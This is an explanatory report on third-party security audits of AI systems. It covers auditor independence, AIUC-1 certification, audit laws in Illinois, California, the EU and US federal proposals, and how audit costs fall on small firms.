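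Comparing five files is enough to expose a firm that copies every report. If the firm copies only one report in five, a random selection of five has about a 26% chance of including at least two copies to compare. Reviewers can improve those odds by choosing the files that the firm finished fastest, since the AICPA also tells them to ask whether timelines were reasonable.

### Who the auditor depends on

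The developer usually chooses the auditor, pays the bill and decides what the audit covers, while the losses from a poor audit fall mostly on other people. If the refund agent's developer gets one quote for $60,000 and another for $6,000, and the retailer asks only whether a report exists, the developer has little reason to choose the more expensive audit. The $60,000 auditor could also lose repeat business by being strict, and a client who returns every year for five years is worth $300,000.

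Auditors have reasons to resist pressure to write favourable reports. They can lose their licences, their clients' customers may reject a weak report, and some developers want to know about flaws in their systems. These incentives are effective only if someone eventually checks the auditor's work.

Compliance platforms can make an auditor's financial dependence worse. Suppose an audit firm signs 200 reports a year at $5,000 each, and one platform refers 160 of those clients. The firm would lose $5,000 a year if one client left, but it could lose $800,000 if the platform sent its clients elsewhere. An auditor that could resist pressure from any single client might still be unable to resist it from the platform.

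Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, on the AICPA's ethics rules, treats such a concentration of referrals as a threat to the auditor's independence. It also lists platforms that impose deadlines, sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, or sell the examination as part of a package and set the fee. Some contracts require the auditor to pay the platform for access to evidence. An auditor who can't reduce a serious threat to an acceptable level should turn the work down. These rules bind accountants but not platforms, so if an auditor resigns on principle, the platform can look for a less scrupulous one.

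### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy is disclosure. A report could state who chose the auditor, who referred the client, and what share of the auditor's income comes from that source. The AICPA's rules already require auditors to disclose referral fees in writing, but only to the client, who may not mind. The retailer reading the report needs the information more. Disclosure would still leave the conflict in place, and a reader who learns that 80% of an auditor's clients come from one platform can't tell how much to discount the conclusions.

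Cooling-off periods would stop auditors from taking a job with a developer soon after auditing it, and stop a developer's former staff from auditing it soon after they leave. Frontier auditors are already scarce, and a two-year ban on such moves would leave even fewer and might deter people from auditing at all. Qualified people are easier to find in the SOC 2 market, but auditors there are more likely to be swayed by next year's fee than by the hope of a job with the client.

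Somebody other than the developer could pay for the audit. If 50 shops that use the refund agent each commissioned their own audit at $72,400, they would spend $3.6 million on largely the same work. They could share one audit, but each shop would gain by waiting for the others to pay for it. A levy on developers, with an independent body assigning the auditors, would avoid that problem. The levy would probably require a law, and an auditor with a guaranteed fee has little reason to test thoroughly unless somebody checks the result.

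An auditor can also depend on a company without being paid by it. METR took no fee for investigating OpenAI's agents, but it relied on OpenAI for transcripts, computing credits and the invitation to return.

Accreditation means that an outside body confirms an auditor's competence before the auditor may issue certificates, as happens for ISO/IEC 42001. A competent auditor can still do careless work on a particular job. Credentials can also mislead. American accounting firms that sign SOC 2 reports normally have to enrol in peer review, but Pearlman, in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, notes that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due only after 18 months. A firm signing 20 reports a week could issue about 1,500 before that review is due, while truthfully calling itself enrolled. Pearlman adds that the same people could then start another firm and get another 18 months.

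The most thorough remedy is a body that inspects auditors' finished work, as the PCAOB does for auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its 2025 inspections found far fewer cases of auditors failing to gather enough evidence for their opinions than its 2024 inspections did, according to the Journal of Accountancy. This is consistent with inspection improving audits, but the drop could have other causes, such as a different selection of audits.

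Accountants who perform SOC 2 examinations inspect one another through peer review. The AICPA runs a further check, called enhanced oversight, in which an expert repeats part of a reviewer's work to see whether the conclusion was right. Inspectors of frontier audits would need access to the same secrets as the auditors and the same rare skills, so an inspection body would compete with auditors for staff.

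If the allegations against Delve are true, inspection is the remedy most likely to have caught the problem early, because one person can compare many reports. Disclosure would have shown buyers the relationship between the platform and the auditors, but not that the reports were copies. Accreditation would have helped only if the accrediting body had looked at finished reports.

### AIUC's several roles

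AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, tests agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified developers. Each role gives it some reason to want more certificates. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step.

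AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC itself. Co-founder Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". An insurer also learns from claims which failures happen in practice, and could use that knowledge to improve the standard.

The strength of this incentive depends on who pays the claims. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a firm that sells AI security testing, says AIUC is exposed through commission and "contingent commission" on a partner insurer's policies. Contingent commission is a bonus that usually depends on how profitable the policies are. Suppose the partner sells $5 million of policies and pays AIUC 15% regardless of claims, plus 5% in a good year. In a year of heavy claims, the insurer could lose millions, while AIUC would lose its $250,000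 bonus and keep $750,000.

The founders' argument still has some merit, since an insurer that kept losing money on certified agents would probably end the partnership. But that would take years of claims, and the insurer's losses wouldn't reflect harm that never leads to a claim, such as a leak of shoppers' records that nobody traces back to the agent.

The outside audit firms are a partial check. Schellman says it only does assessments and has no consulting work to sell to the same client. Sensiba names BDO and Grant Thornton among the several firms AIUC has accredited, and both have reputations to protect well beyond AI. But AIUC decides who may audit against its standard, and the firms compete for clients who can switch auditors the next year. The firms also don't run the technical tests, which are the part of AIUC-1 that goes furthest beyond an ordinary SOC 2 report.

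A stronger check may come from the accounting profession. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA announced a partnership with AIUC in October 2026 on a new certification, which the partners call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The certification is in a pilot phase, and a full launch is expected in early 2027. If the new audits come under the AICPA's standards and peer review, someone other than AIUC will inspect the auditors. The partnership would do less to answer the critics if AIUC still ran the tests and sold the insurance. The AICPA would also have a stake in the success of a product whose auditors it may have to discipline.

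### How to read a report

Developers share SOC 2 reports only with certain readers, so a buyer who has seen just a badge on a website usually has to ask for the full report. Most of the answers to these questions should be in it, and the developer or auditor can provide the rest.

- **Who signed it?** Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) recommends checking the auditor's licence, independence and peer review status. A completed review is worth more than enrolment.
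- **How did the auditor get the work?** If a platform referred the client, ask whether it also set the fee or the deadline. A promise of a "100% pass rate" may break the AICPA's advertising rules.
- **What did the audit cover?** Zeltser warns that a certificate for "the agent", with no model version, tools or data flows named, usually won't cover what the buyer uses.
- **When did the testing happen?** A SOC 2 report states its date or period. For AIUC-1, ask for the latest quarterly test results as well as the certificate.
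- **How did the auditor test each control?** "Inspected payment records for 25 refunds" is much stronger evidence than "asked the manager whether refunds are checked". In AIUC-1, documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and on harm to society, so a buyer should ask which ones involved a test.
- **Does the report fit the product?** A report on the refund agent that never mentions refunds probably came from a template. AAFCPAs' *Understanding SOC Automation* (2026) treats outdated or unnecessary material as another sign of this.
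- **What is still wrong?** Look for open findings, and for fixes that the developer announced but nobody retested.
- **What could the developer remove?** This matters most for frontier developers, which often have the right to redact. The auditor should state whether any missing material affected the conclusions.

A clean report, one with no problems in it, also deserves scrutiny. AAFCPAs notes that most organisations have some exceptions, meaning cases where a control did not work as described, or some controls the auditor could not test. If an auditor tests 80 controls and each independently has a 2% chance of producing an exception, about one honest report in five will be clean, so a single clean report is not unusual. Five in a row from the same auditor would happen by chance about once in 3,000 times. A buyer who receives a clean report can therefore ask the audit firm how many of its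 last 20 reports contained an exception.

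## Which developers must be audited, and by whom?

Illinois is the only US state whose law requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. The other American measures regulate auditors, order studies, record voluntary promises or have yet to pass. EU law requires outside checks in some cases. Most firms that sell products built on AI are not legally required to have their security audited, but their customers can insist on it.

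| Rule | Does it require an outside audit? | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | From 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | No; developers publish their own accounts | January 2026 (SB 53), January 2027 (RAISE) |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No; they set rules for auditors | 1 January 2028 and 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | No; it orders a study | Report due 1 November 2026 |
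| White House accord | No; six companies have promised to hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Yes, if Congress passes it | About a year after enactment |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | For a minority of systems | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Yes, with exceptions, for firms that sign | August 2025 |

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that meet two tests. The developer must have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Together with its affiliates, it must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The refund agent's developer meets neither test because it rents its model and its revenue is far too small.

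Each year, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for handling such risks. The framework must cover how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages models that only its own staff use. The audit therefore covers much more of the company than a product audit would, but it would not cover a leak of shoppers' records, because that is not a catastrophic risk.

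The developer writes the framework, and the auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows it. If a framework allows 500 employees to copy the weights and 600 can do so, the auditor should report a deviation, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether 500 is too many. A developer that promises little could therefore get a clean report more easily than one that promises a lot. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority, which could expose some weaknesses that the framework does not cover.

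The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Act does not create a licence for auditors or stop them from taking a job with the developer afterwards. Because frontier auditing has few accepted standards, the first auditors will largely have to choose their own methods.

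Developers must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. They may require the auditor to read these on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews or access to a working model, so an auditor who wanted either might have to argue that it counts as material.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions. State officials are entitled only to the redacted report. If a developer removed an embarrassing passage and called it a trade secret, officials might have no easy way to check that claim.

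A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping one audit could be less than the price of a deep one. Damage to the company's reputation would probably deter it more than the fine.

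Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audit duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that month would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first report, which may not appear until late 2028 or later.

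### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three states' laws very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, groups SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act as rules under which developers mostly assess themselves and disclose the results. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but it relies on the developer's own account of what happened.

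The incident reporting that SB 53 requires can reveal little. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* notes that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because it defines critical safety incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

In September 2026, California passed two more laws, which regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. The first, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a state agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. This is narrower than the description in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, which applies the ban to any AI audit.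 An auditor checking a developer's compliance with SB 53 would have to register, but one testing a retailer's refund agent probably would not, unless the audit also covered controls that state law requires.

To register, an auditor provides contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedure, and pays a fee. The state does not test the auditor's skill and must announce that registration is not an endorsement. The rules for the audit itself are stricter. The auditor must assign competent people, keep the evidence for ten years, and tell the client about any gaps in what the auditor could see. The report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

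Auditors may not review their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. Someone who played a major role in the audited work while employed by the client must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped this. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards instead. An auditor who breaks the law can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General.

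The second law does more to test auditors' competence. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies. It can suspend or end a designation for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

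Developers have less reason to hire these organisations than the bill's supporters first intended. Under an early version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court hearing a claim over harm caused by a certified model would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Under the final law, the audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case, so a carelessly issued certificate can't protect a negligent developer.

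Illinois audits begin on the day California's criteria are due. An auditor could use a California designation to help show that it is competent, though Illinois does not require one.

### Virginia

Virginia is further behind. The General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (HB 797, 2026) ordered a study of whether the state should set up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems. The commission has to consider licensing these organisations only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

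Legislators set aside $25,000 for the study, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That would pay for about 12 days of an auditor's time at the $2,000 daily rate used for the refund agent. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as its supporters hope. Until then, Virginia places no duty on developers or auditors.

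### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which December reports list under its owner, SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement with the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that includes internal controls, outside evaluation and a board committee to review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

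The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, such as those that stop models from unexpectedly entering other systems. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

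A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, before the auditor had examined anything. The auditor's task is also vague. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the team and the auditor are to "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from reading a monthly summary to working inside the company. The published commitments don't specify the auditor's qualifications either.

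The accord may still bring auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires an audit, and the companies could use that year to prepare. The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois lets developers follow a federal rule instead of its own law only if that rule requires an equivalent audit, and the accord is voluntary.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further than Illinois. It divides frontier developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own framework, much as in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would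 also need continuous assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

The bill would cover some developers that Illinois leaves out. A laboratory that earned $100 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would need an audit under the bill but not in Illinois. Conversely, a profitable company with $600 million in annual revenue that trained a frontier model while spending less than $1 billion would be subject only to the Illinois rule.

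The licensed organisation would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the developer follows them. In the earlier example, it would have to consider whether letting 500 employees copy the weights is safe. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is more useful than the Illinois audit's but much harder to apply, because there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic.

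The licensed organisation would have access to staff and systems as well as documents. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer could not soften it first. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give it a strong reason to report weaknesses, perhaps including minor ones. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the organisation would also have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

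The penalties are far larger than those in Illinois. A developer could owe up to $1 million per day for each violation, so a full year without a required audit could cost $365 million.

If the bill passed, annual audits would begin within a year. The continuous assessments would begin within a year after the government licensed the first organisation able to do them, so a shortage of qualified applicants could delay them indefinitely. The bill would also override state rules on frontier audits, including the Illinois law.

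The FRONTIER Act does not look close to passing. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July, and in September it was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Prompted by the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the bill that month and add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). At the end of that month, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation.

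### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats high-risk systems separately from general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit, or if it is a safety component in a regulated product. Before selling it, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's rules on matters such as data, human oversight and cybersecurity. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

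Developers carry out this assessment themselves for most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, so a label showing that a hiring tool conforms to EU law is usually the developer's own declaration. An outside organisation, called a notified body, has to do the assessment for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, when the developer has not fully applied the EU's official technical standards. Products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices, also go to a notified body. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, since ordinary customer service is not on the list.

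Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Fines for breaching the duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The strictest duties fall on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses such a risk. These developers must test their models for serious risks and protect them against theft and attack.

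A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to meet these duties. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to using independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal because frontier auditors are scarce. The code treats security reviews separately, and expects developers to bring in outsiders when their own staff lack the expertise. A developer whose staff have that expertise can therefore review the security of its weights internally while outsiders evaluate the model.

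### Duties that come from customers

None of these laws is likely to make the refund agent's developer hire a security auditor, but the retailer can refuse to buy the agent without an audit. The contract could require an annual audit by a firm the retailer approves, delivery of the full report, and new tests whenever the developer changes the model or adds a tool. A contract can set the same terms as a statute and be stricter about the product itself. If the developer breaks those terms, it could lose the sale or have to pay damages.

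Insurers can also push developers to get audited. Suppose insurance for the refund agent costs $40,000 a year and an insurer offers certified developers a 25% discount. The $10,000 saving would not justify an audit that costs $72,400. But if the retailer requires insurance and no insurer will cover an unaudited agent, the developer has to buy the audit to make the sale.

Government buyers can also require audits through their purchasing rules. FedRAMP, for example, applies only to cloud companies that want federal agencies as customers. It applies to small and large suppliers alike, because it depends on who the customer is.

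Airia (2026), which sells software for managing AI compliance, predicts that the duties in the Illinois law will spread to other companies through contracts and procurement. They seem more likely to spread to a frontier developer's suppliers than to its customers. If a contractor can access the model weights, an auditor checking the developer's security will want the contractor's records, and the developer will need a contract that requires the contractor to provide them. The law gives developers no similar reason to demand an audit of every company that uses their models.

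Contracts are less useful when the customer is small and the supplier is large. The refund agent's developer has little power to make a frontier developer open its offices to an auditor. From 2028, however, the smaller developer should be able to read the redacted Illinois report on its supplier and show it to the retailer, along with the audit of its own agent.

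## How do audit requirements and limited access affect smaller firms?

An audit usually costs a small firm a larger share of its revenue than a big one, because much of the work is the same for both. The auditor has to agree a scope, read the code and write a report however many customers the product has. Bigger firms give the auditor more to examine, but as a firm grows, its revenue usually rises much faster than its audit bill.

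| Audit and price | Share of $2 million revenue | Share of $50 million | Share of $5 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refund agent, $72,400 | 3.6% | 0.14% | 0.001% |
| AAL-1, low estimate, $300,000 | 15% | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| AAL-2, low estimate, $1 million | 50% | 2% | 0.02% |

A firm with $2 million in revenue is unlikely to need either of the frontier audits. Illinois requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for which a $1 million audit costs less than 0.2% of revenue. The burden on small firms comes mainly from customers' requirements. If the refund agent's developer makes a 10% profit on $2 million, its $72,400 audit would use up more than a third of that profit. The bill grows if one customer wants SOC 2, another wants AIUC-1 and a third sends its own questionnaire.

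Illinois's audit requirement doesn't start until 2028, and certificates for AI agents are very new, so the best numbers on how audits affect small firms come from older rules in other fields.

### Small public companies

After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American public companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting and to have an outside auditor check that assessment. Congress later exempted many small and young companies from the outside check.

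GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, estimates the cost of the outside check. Auditors rarely bill for it separately, so GAO looked at how total audit fees changed when companies lost their exemption from it. In a sample of 98 companies, fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees rose by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies prepared early, and by $47,000 the year after. The sample doesn't represent all public companies, but other studies also found that fees went up.

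Audit fees were highest relative to revenue at the smallest companies. According to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, GAO found in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. These figures cover the whole audit, so they don't measure how much Sarbanes-Oxley added.

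Evidence on the benefits is mixed. According to the SEC, the US stock market regulator, about 2.5% of the smaller exempt companies had to correct serious errors in their published accounts each year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that had the outside check. The rate was 4% among "emerging growth companies", a mostly younger group that is also exempt, but their youth may explain the errors better than the missing check does.

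Outside auditors also missed many problems. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had criticised the controls of only 34% of these companies beforehand and had approved the controls of the rest.

Exempt companies saved money, and one biotech firm expected to put about $1 million of savings into research in 2020. But some may have raised less money from selling shares. Several studies in GAO's review found that emerging growth companies sold their shares at a bigger discount when they went public, which suggests that investors wanted compensation for knowing less about them.

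Regulators have changed their minds about which companies to exempt from audit requirements. In 2011, SEC staff studied companies with $75 million to $250 million in publicly held shares and found no specific evidence that the savings from an exemption would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Claims Journal's *Mid-size Companies Should Comply with Sarbanes-Oxley* (2011). In May 2026, the SEC proposed a much wider exemption, raising one of the main size thresholds from $700 million to $2 billion (King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026)). Qualifying companies would make up 80.8% of those filing on domestic forms but only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*.

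The pattern of costs, including the jump in the first year, probably carries over to AI, but the case for exempting small companies is weaker there. Investors can lose roughly what a company's shares are worth, so exempting small companies puts little of their money at risk. A small AI firm, however, can do far more damage than its size suggests. If the refund agent served 500 shops and an attacker took $3,000 a day from each, the losses would reach $1.5 million a day, or three quarters of the developer's annual revenue.

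### Defence suppliers

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is closer to an AI security audit. Since 2016, the Pentagon has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to follow 110 security rules. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), inspectors found in 2019 that contractors were not following the rules consistently. CMMC was meant to verify compliance, in many cases through an outside assessment every three years.

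Official estimates of the cost vary widely, largely because they count different things.

| Estimate | With self-assessment | With outside assessment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pentagon, small firm | $37,196 | $104,670 |
| Pentagon, larger firm | $48,827 | $117,768 |
| Small Business Administration, small firm | $388,600 | $593,800 |

According to Pentagon figures that the compliance firm Lazarus Alliance reproduces, a small firm would pay 89% as much as a larger one for an outside assessment. PreVeil's *CMMC Certification Costs* breaks down the small firm's $104,670 total into $76,743 for the assessment itself, $20,699 for preparation, and the rest for reporting and annual declarations.

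The Pentagon left the cost of following the 110 rules out of its estimate, on the grounds that contractors should already have paid it, according to a passage from the proposed rule quoted by Jivoo. The SBA (2026), the government agency that supports small businesses, estimates total compliance costs and says they "can reach" the amounts in the table. By its figures, dropping the outside assessment would save a firm about a third of the total, but the firm would still have to pay to secure its systems and assess itself. A small AI firm with weak security would also need to budget for repairs as well as for the auditor.

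CMMC also ran short of assessors. GAO reports that the programme had authorised 92 assessment firms and certified 633 assessors by December 2025. More than 100,000 companies needed an outside assessment. If each assessment took three people a week, those 633 assessors could complete little more than a quarter of the assessments needed in each three-year cycle. In March 2026, GAO warned that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage and that costs might drive small firms away.

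Four months later, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments that were due to begin in November. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told reporters that "the math just simply doesn't math" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*). Contractors must still follow the rules and assess themselves, and the government will inspect some of them, according to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

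Buyers can't rely on self-assessment scores alone. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the share of defence contractors with high confidence in their self-assessed readiness fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. Yet their reported scores reached a record high, according to *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026). Contractors may be inflating their scores, or they may have learned enough about the rules to doubt their earlier answers.

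The suspension was popular but did not end demand for certificates. More than half of the over 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the suspension (SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026)). In a survey by Redspin, which carries out these assessments, most respondents already had the certificate or were still working towards it (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Redspin's contacts are probably keener on certification than most contractors, but some firms evidently expect a certificate to help them win work.

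The Illinois audit law covers only a few frontier developers, so it is unlikely to create a queue of 100,000 firms. Large customers could create one if they all demanded the same certificate. AI auditors would also be at a disadvantage, because they have no settled list of 110 rules to check.

### EU data-protection law

A law can hurt small suppliers by placing duties on their customers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, makes companies responsible for choosing suppliers that handle personal data properly, though it does not generally require an outside audit.

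Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites as enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began in May 2018. Within a week, the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which made the market 17% more concentrated. Most of this effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

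Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and linked the GDPR to the exit of about a third of them and a halving in the number of new apps. Some of the lost apps may have had few users or poor privacy protections, so the count may overstate the harm to consumers.

A retailer worried about AI might likewise choose a famous supplier over an unknown one, even if the unknown supplier's product is safer. But the GDPR studies measure the effect of a whole law, and an audit requirement alone would probably have a smaller one.

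### Do audits protect large companies from competition?

Critics of audit requirements argue that fixed costs keep new firms out and leave the market to companies that can easily pay. Experience in the defence programme supports their argument about cost. In a memo quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, the Pentagon said that costs and the shortage of assessors were pushing small businesses to "opt out" of its contracts. A shortage may also hurt small firms because auditors have good reason to serve their biggest clients first.

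An audit can also cost money without protecting anyone. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It gives the example of a New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Supporters reply that exemptions leave risky products unchecked. They also see audits as a way for an unknown firm to compete with large companies that can rely on their reputations. If a certificate helped the refund agent's developer win big retailers worth $25,000 a year each after other costs, the income from three of them would cover the cost of the audit.

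That advantage shrinks as certificates become common, and once every rival has one, the certificate is just a cost of entering the market. The advantage also disappears if buyers can't tell a thorough audit from a $6,000 package like those Delve sold, which puts a small firm that pays for real testing at a financial disadvantage to one that doesn't.

Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, accepts part of each argument. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) writes that assurance too expensive for small firms "would leave gaps across the market", and that expectations should match the risks. Schellman would gain if more small firms bought audits, but the point is sound, because small firms that can't afford to meet a standard will go unaudited or leave the market, and neither makes their products safer.

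Much of the disagreement is about whether a firm's size is a good guide to the harm it could cause. Size is a fairly good guide for frontier models, because training them is extremely expensive, but a poor one for products built on those models. A rule based on what a product can do, such as how much money it can move or how many people's records it can read, would exempt a small firm's help-page chatbot but not its refund agent. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than one based on revenue, because a firm's revenue is easier to check than its agent's permissions.

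### Firms that can't inspect their supplier's model

A firm that rents a model usually can't see its weights, training data or safety tests. The firm's auditor can send the model thousands of probes and examine everything built around it, but can't inspect the weights for a backdoor. A small firm also has little power to negotiate, since losing its business would hardly affect a frontier developer.

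If 1,000 such firms each paid for five auditor days to test the same rented model, they would spend $10 million in total, and none of them could examine the model's internals. A single AAL-1 audit of that model would cost far less and give the auditor better access. It makes more sense for the supplier to commission one audit and share the results with its customers.

A small firm could avoid needing a supplier's permission by building on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and inspect. But it would still have to find and pay someone who can interpret the weights, and few product auditors have that skill. Downloading the weights also doesn't reveal the training data or how the developer tested the model.

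### Auditors and researchers without access

Small audit firms and academics face similar problems as evaluators. Frontier developers choose which evaluators get access, and one with a record of past projects is easier to trust than a new one. Hurel and colleagues say that uncertainty about security is stifling the field, because developers restrict access and leave evaluators without the information they need.

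Meeting a developer's security demands is another largely fixed cost. Locked-down computers, background checks and a secure office cost a team of four nearly as much as a team of ten. Under CMMC, assessment firms must pass a government security assessment before they can assess anyone. GAO found that at the end of 2025, 14 firms had passed but were waiting for authorisation, and another 14 were waiting for their assessment. Such checks are sensible for people who will see sensitive data, but they slow the growth of a profession already short of staff.

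Computing can cost more than staff. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 in credits, which a university group would struggle to fund without the developer's help.

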